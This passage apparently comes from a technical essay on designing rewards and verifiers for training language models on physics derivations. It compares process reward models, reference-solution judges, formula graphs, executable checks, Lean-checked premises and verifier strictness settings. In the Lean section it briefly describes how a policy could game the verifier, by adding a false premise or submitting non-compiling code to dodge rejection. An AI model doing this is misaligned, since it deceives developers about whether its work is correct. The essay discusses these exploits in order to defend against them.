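Here r_{i,k} is the PRM's score for step k of solution i, and S_i is the number of steps in that solution.

The gate prevented a large drop in mathematics accuracy. A 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 39.8% of the MATH-500 problems after training on answers alone and 14.2% after training on PRM scores alone. Training on PRM scores only when all answers were wrong gave 39.6%, and the full method gave 41.6%. The differences were small for a 7-billion-parameter model, which solved 61.7% with answers alone and 62.3% with the full method.

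With the gate, a correct truncated series in a physics solution keeps its full reward whenever another solution in the group has a wrong answer. But the PRM has the most influence on the hardest problems. After a round of ordinary training, the small model still got every sampled answer wrong on 78% of the problems in one difficult training set. In the same work, the PRM gave low scores to many correct solutions on harder problems.

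A false alarm can then train the policy away from a valid method when the derivation failed for some other reason. Suppose two four-step derivations each end with an arithmetic slip that the PRM scores at 0.2, and every other step deserves 0.9. Without false alarms, the second step of each has an advantage of +0.45. If the second step of one is a valid truncation and the PRM gives it 0.1, its advantage falls to −0.17, while the advantage of the other derivation's second step rises to +0.74. The update moves the policy away from truncation, although truncation did not cause the wrong answer. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that a PRM's systematic biases can still affect these updates.

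### Reference solutions, formula graphs and physical laws

The remaining ways to anchor the reward compare the reasoning with something fixed. When Jaiswal and colleagues train a model, GPT-4o looks for the first step that deviates from a reference solution. Accuracy improved substantially. For example, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 64.4% over five benchmarks, compared with 44.8% when only prompted to reason step by step.

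But a step can deviate from the reference solution without being wrong. Suppose the reference solution for the anharmonic oscillator diagonalizes a matrix, and the policy starts a perturbation expansion at step 2 of a ten-step derivation. If the judge treats that as the first error, the reward is 2/11, or 0.18. With a reference that uses perturbation theory, the same derivation could earn 1. Jaiswal and colleagues note that systematic mistakes by GPT-4o would corrupt the reward without showing up in the accuracy figures. Their method also helped least with the kind of error that matters most here, applying a concept wrongly, which includes using a principle outside its validity conditions. This still occurred in more than 42% of the wrong solutions for every model. One improvement is to write several reference solutions that use different methods and count only the best match, but this multiplies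 the work for each problem.

PRISM-Physics, one of the benchmarks in the audit by Ansari and colleagues, stores a reference solution as a graph in which each formula points to the formulas derived from it. A program then looks for equivalent formulas in the solution being graded. This allows for different orderings and notation, which a step-by-step comparison may not. The scoring determines how a different valid method is graded. If every formula in the graph has to appear, the method loses marks. If matching the final formula also earns credit for everything leading up to it, the method passes, but so does a wrong derivation that ends with the right formula. The program must also recognize equivalent expressions, and failure to do so was a common problem in that audit.

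Executable checks can in principle accept any correct method. The checker in *Axiomatic World Modeling*, by Yang, Liu and colleagues, for example, tests only whether known physical relations hold. A developer could fix its false alarm on the gas cycle by adding the other sign convention to the test. To handle approximations, each test also needs a tolerance based on the accuracy the problem requires, because a truncated series satisfies an exact relation only up to the size of the omitted terms.

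| Basis for the reward | Can it penalize a valid alternative route? | Can a wrong derivation with the right answer pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | Only if the answer's form or accuracy fails the check | Yes |
| Step scores when all answers are wrong | Yes, on those problems | Yes |
| Comparison with a reference solution | Yes, if the judge treats a different method as an error | Less often, if the judge finds the error |
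| Formula graph | Yes, if every formula has to match | Yes, if the final formula earns full credit |
| Executable physical laws | Yes, if the tests assume a convention or lack a tolerance | Yes, if no test covers the wrong step |

### Declaring the assumptions and checking the rest by machine

The most thorough repair is to write down the physics assumptions as premises and let a computer check everything that follows, as Douglas and colleagues suggested for theories that mathematics can't yet handle. A 2026 Lean treatment of the Seiberg-Witten solution takes this approach. Nathan Seiberg and Edward Witten published the solution in 1994. It describes a supersymmetric gauge theory exactly at low energy, and they reached it by physical argument instead of rigorous proof.

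A training reward could attach a validity condition to each premise. For example, the premise might be that a saddle-point estimate is accurate to 5% if the integrand has a single peak and the barrier is at least ten times the thermal energy. A derivation that uses the estimate would have to prove that both conditions hold for its problem. The double-well derivation would pass when the particle is confined to one well and fail when it can occupy both, because the integrand then has two peaks. Some shortcuts need no premise. The error bound for the truncated series for I(g) has a complete proof, which Lean could check directly.

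The developer has to fix the list of premises in advance. Otherwise the policy could add I(0.1) = 0.9164 as a premise and pass. The premises also have to be consistent. If the list included the ordinary product rule for step and delta functions, it would lead to the contradiction shown earlier, in which θδ equals both δ/2 and δ/3. Lean can prove any statement from a contradiction, so every derivation would pass.

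Machine checking can also reject valid derivations. The policy has to translate its derivation into Lean, and the check fails if the translation contains a mistake or the library lacks a definition. Translation is an obstacle even in ordinary code, as the failed runs in the training by Yang, Liu and colleagues showed. It would be better to treat a failed translation as undecided, but a policy could then avoid rejection by writing code that doesn't compile, so the developer should track how often this happens. Given the resources it requires, this repair makes most sense for a narrow set of derivations that the training uses repeatedly.

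### How strict to make the verifier

Most of these repairs still require choosing a setting, such as the score at which a derivation passes. A looser setting reduces false alarms but lets more errors through. The table compares two settings of one verifier on problems with small and large couplings, using invented error rates and the success rates from the earlier example. The shortcut is valid when the coupling is small, where it is right 80% of the time, but it is always wrong when the coupling is large. The long method is right 55% of the time in both cases.

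| | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Correct shortcut derivations rejected | 40% | 10% |
| Correct long derivations rejected | 5% | 2% |
| Ordinary wrong derivations accepted | 5% | 30% |
| Misapplied shortcuts accepted | 10% | 70% |
| Average reward at small coupling: shortcut / long method | 0.49 / 0.55 | 0.78 / 0.67 |
| Average reward at large coupling: shortcut / long method | 0.10 / 0.55 | 0.70 / 0.67 |

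The strict setting trains the policy to favor the long method at small coupling, where the shortcut is better, and the loose setting trains it to favor the shortcut at large coupling, where the shortcut always fails.

An intermediate verifier setting might reject 20% of correct shortcuts and 3% of correct long derivations, and accept 15% of ordinary errors and 35% of misapplied shortcuts. The shortcut then earns 0.67 at small coupling and 0.35 at large coupling, while the long method earns 0.60 at both. Training therefore favors the right method in each case, the shortcut at small coupling and the long method at large coupling.

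To choose a setting, the developer can calculate the margin by which the better method's reward exceeds the worse one's under each setting, once for problems where the shortcut is valid and once for problems where it fails. Any setting with a negative margin in either case is ruled out. The best of the remaining settings is the one whose smaller margin is largest. For the setting in between, the smaller margin is 0.07. If no setting has two positive margins, changing the cutoff won't help, and the verifier needs a better rubric or more training.

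The four-version audit supplies most of the numbers for this calculation, and the bare and misapplied versions are the most important. The developer also needs each method's success rate, which means having physicists label a sample of the policy's own derivations for correctness. The rule assumes that the policy can learn to choose differently at small and large coupling. This is reasonable when the problem gives the coupling's value, but Yue and Vance's experiments show that a penalty for one category can affect others.

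The right setting may change during training because false alarms probably do more damage as the policy improves. A developer could start with a fairly strict setting and loosen it gradually, repeating the calculation each time.

Leniency can also make it harder to tell whether training worked. When Yang switched to a more lenient model to judge the test answers, the untrained model's score on PhysOlym-A rose from 8.0% to 27.0% and the trained model's rose from 25.6% to 40.2%. The measured improvement from training shrank from 17.6 points to 13.2, and on PhysReason it shrank from 8.3 to 2.8. A developer who loosens the training verifier should therefore keep the evaluation verifier fixed.
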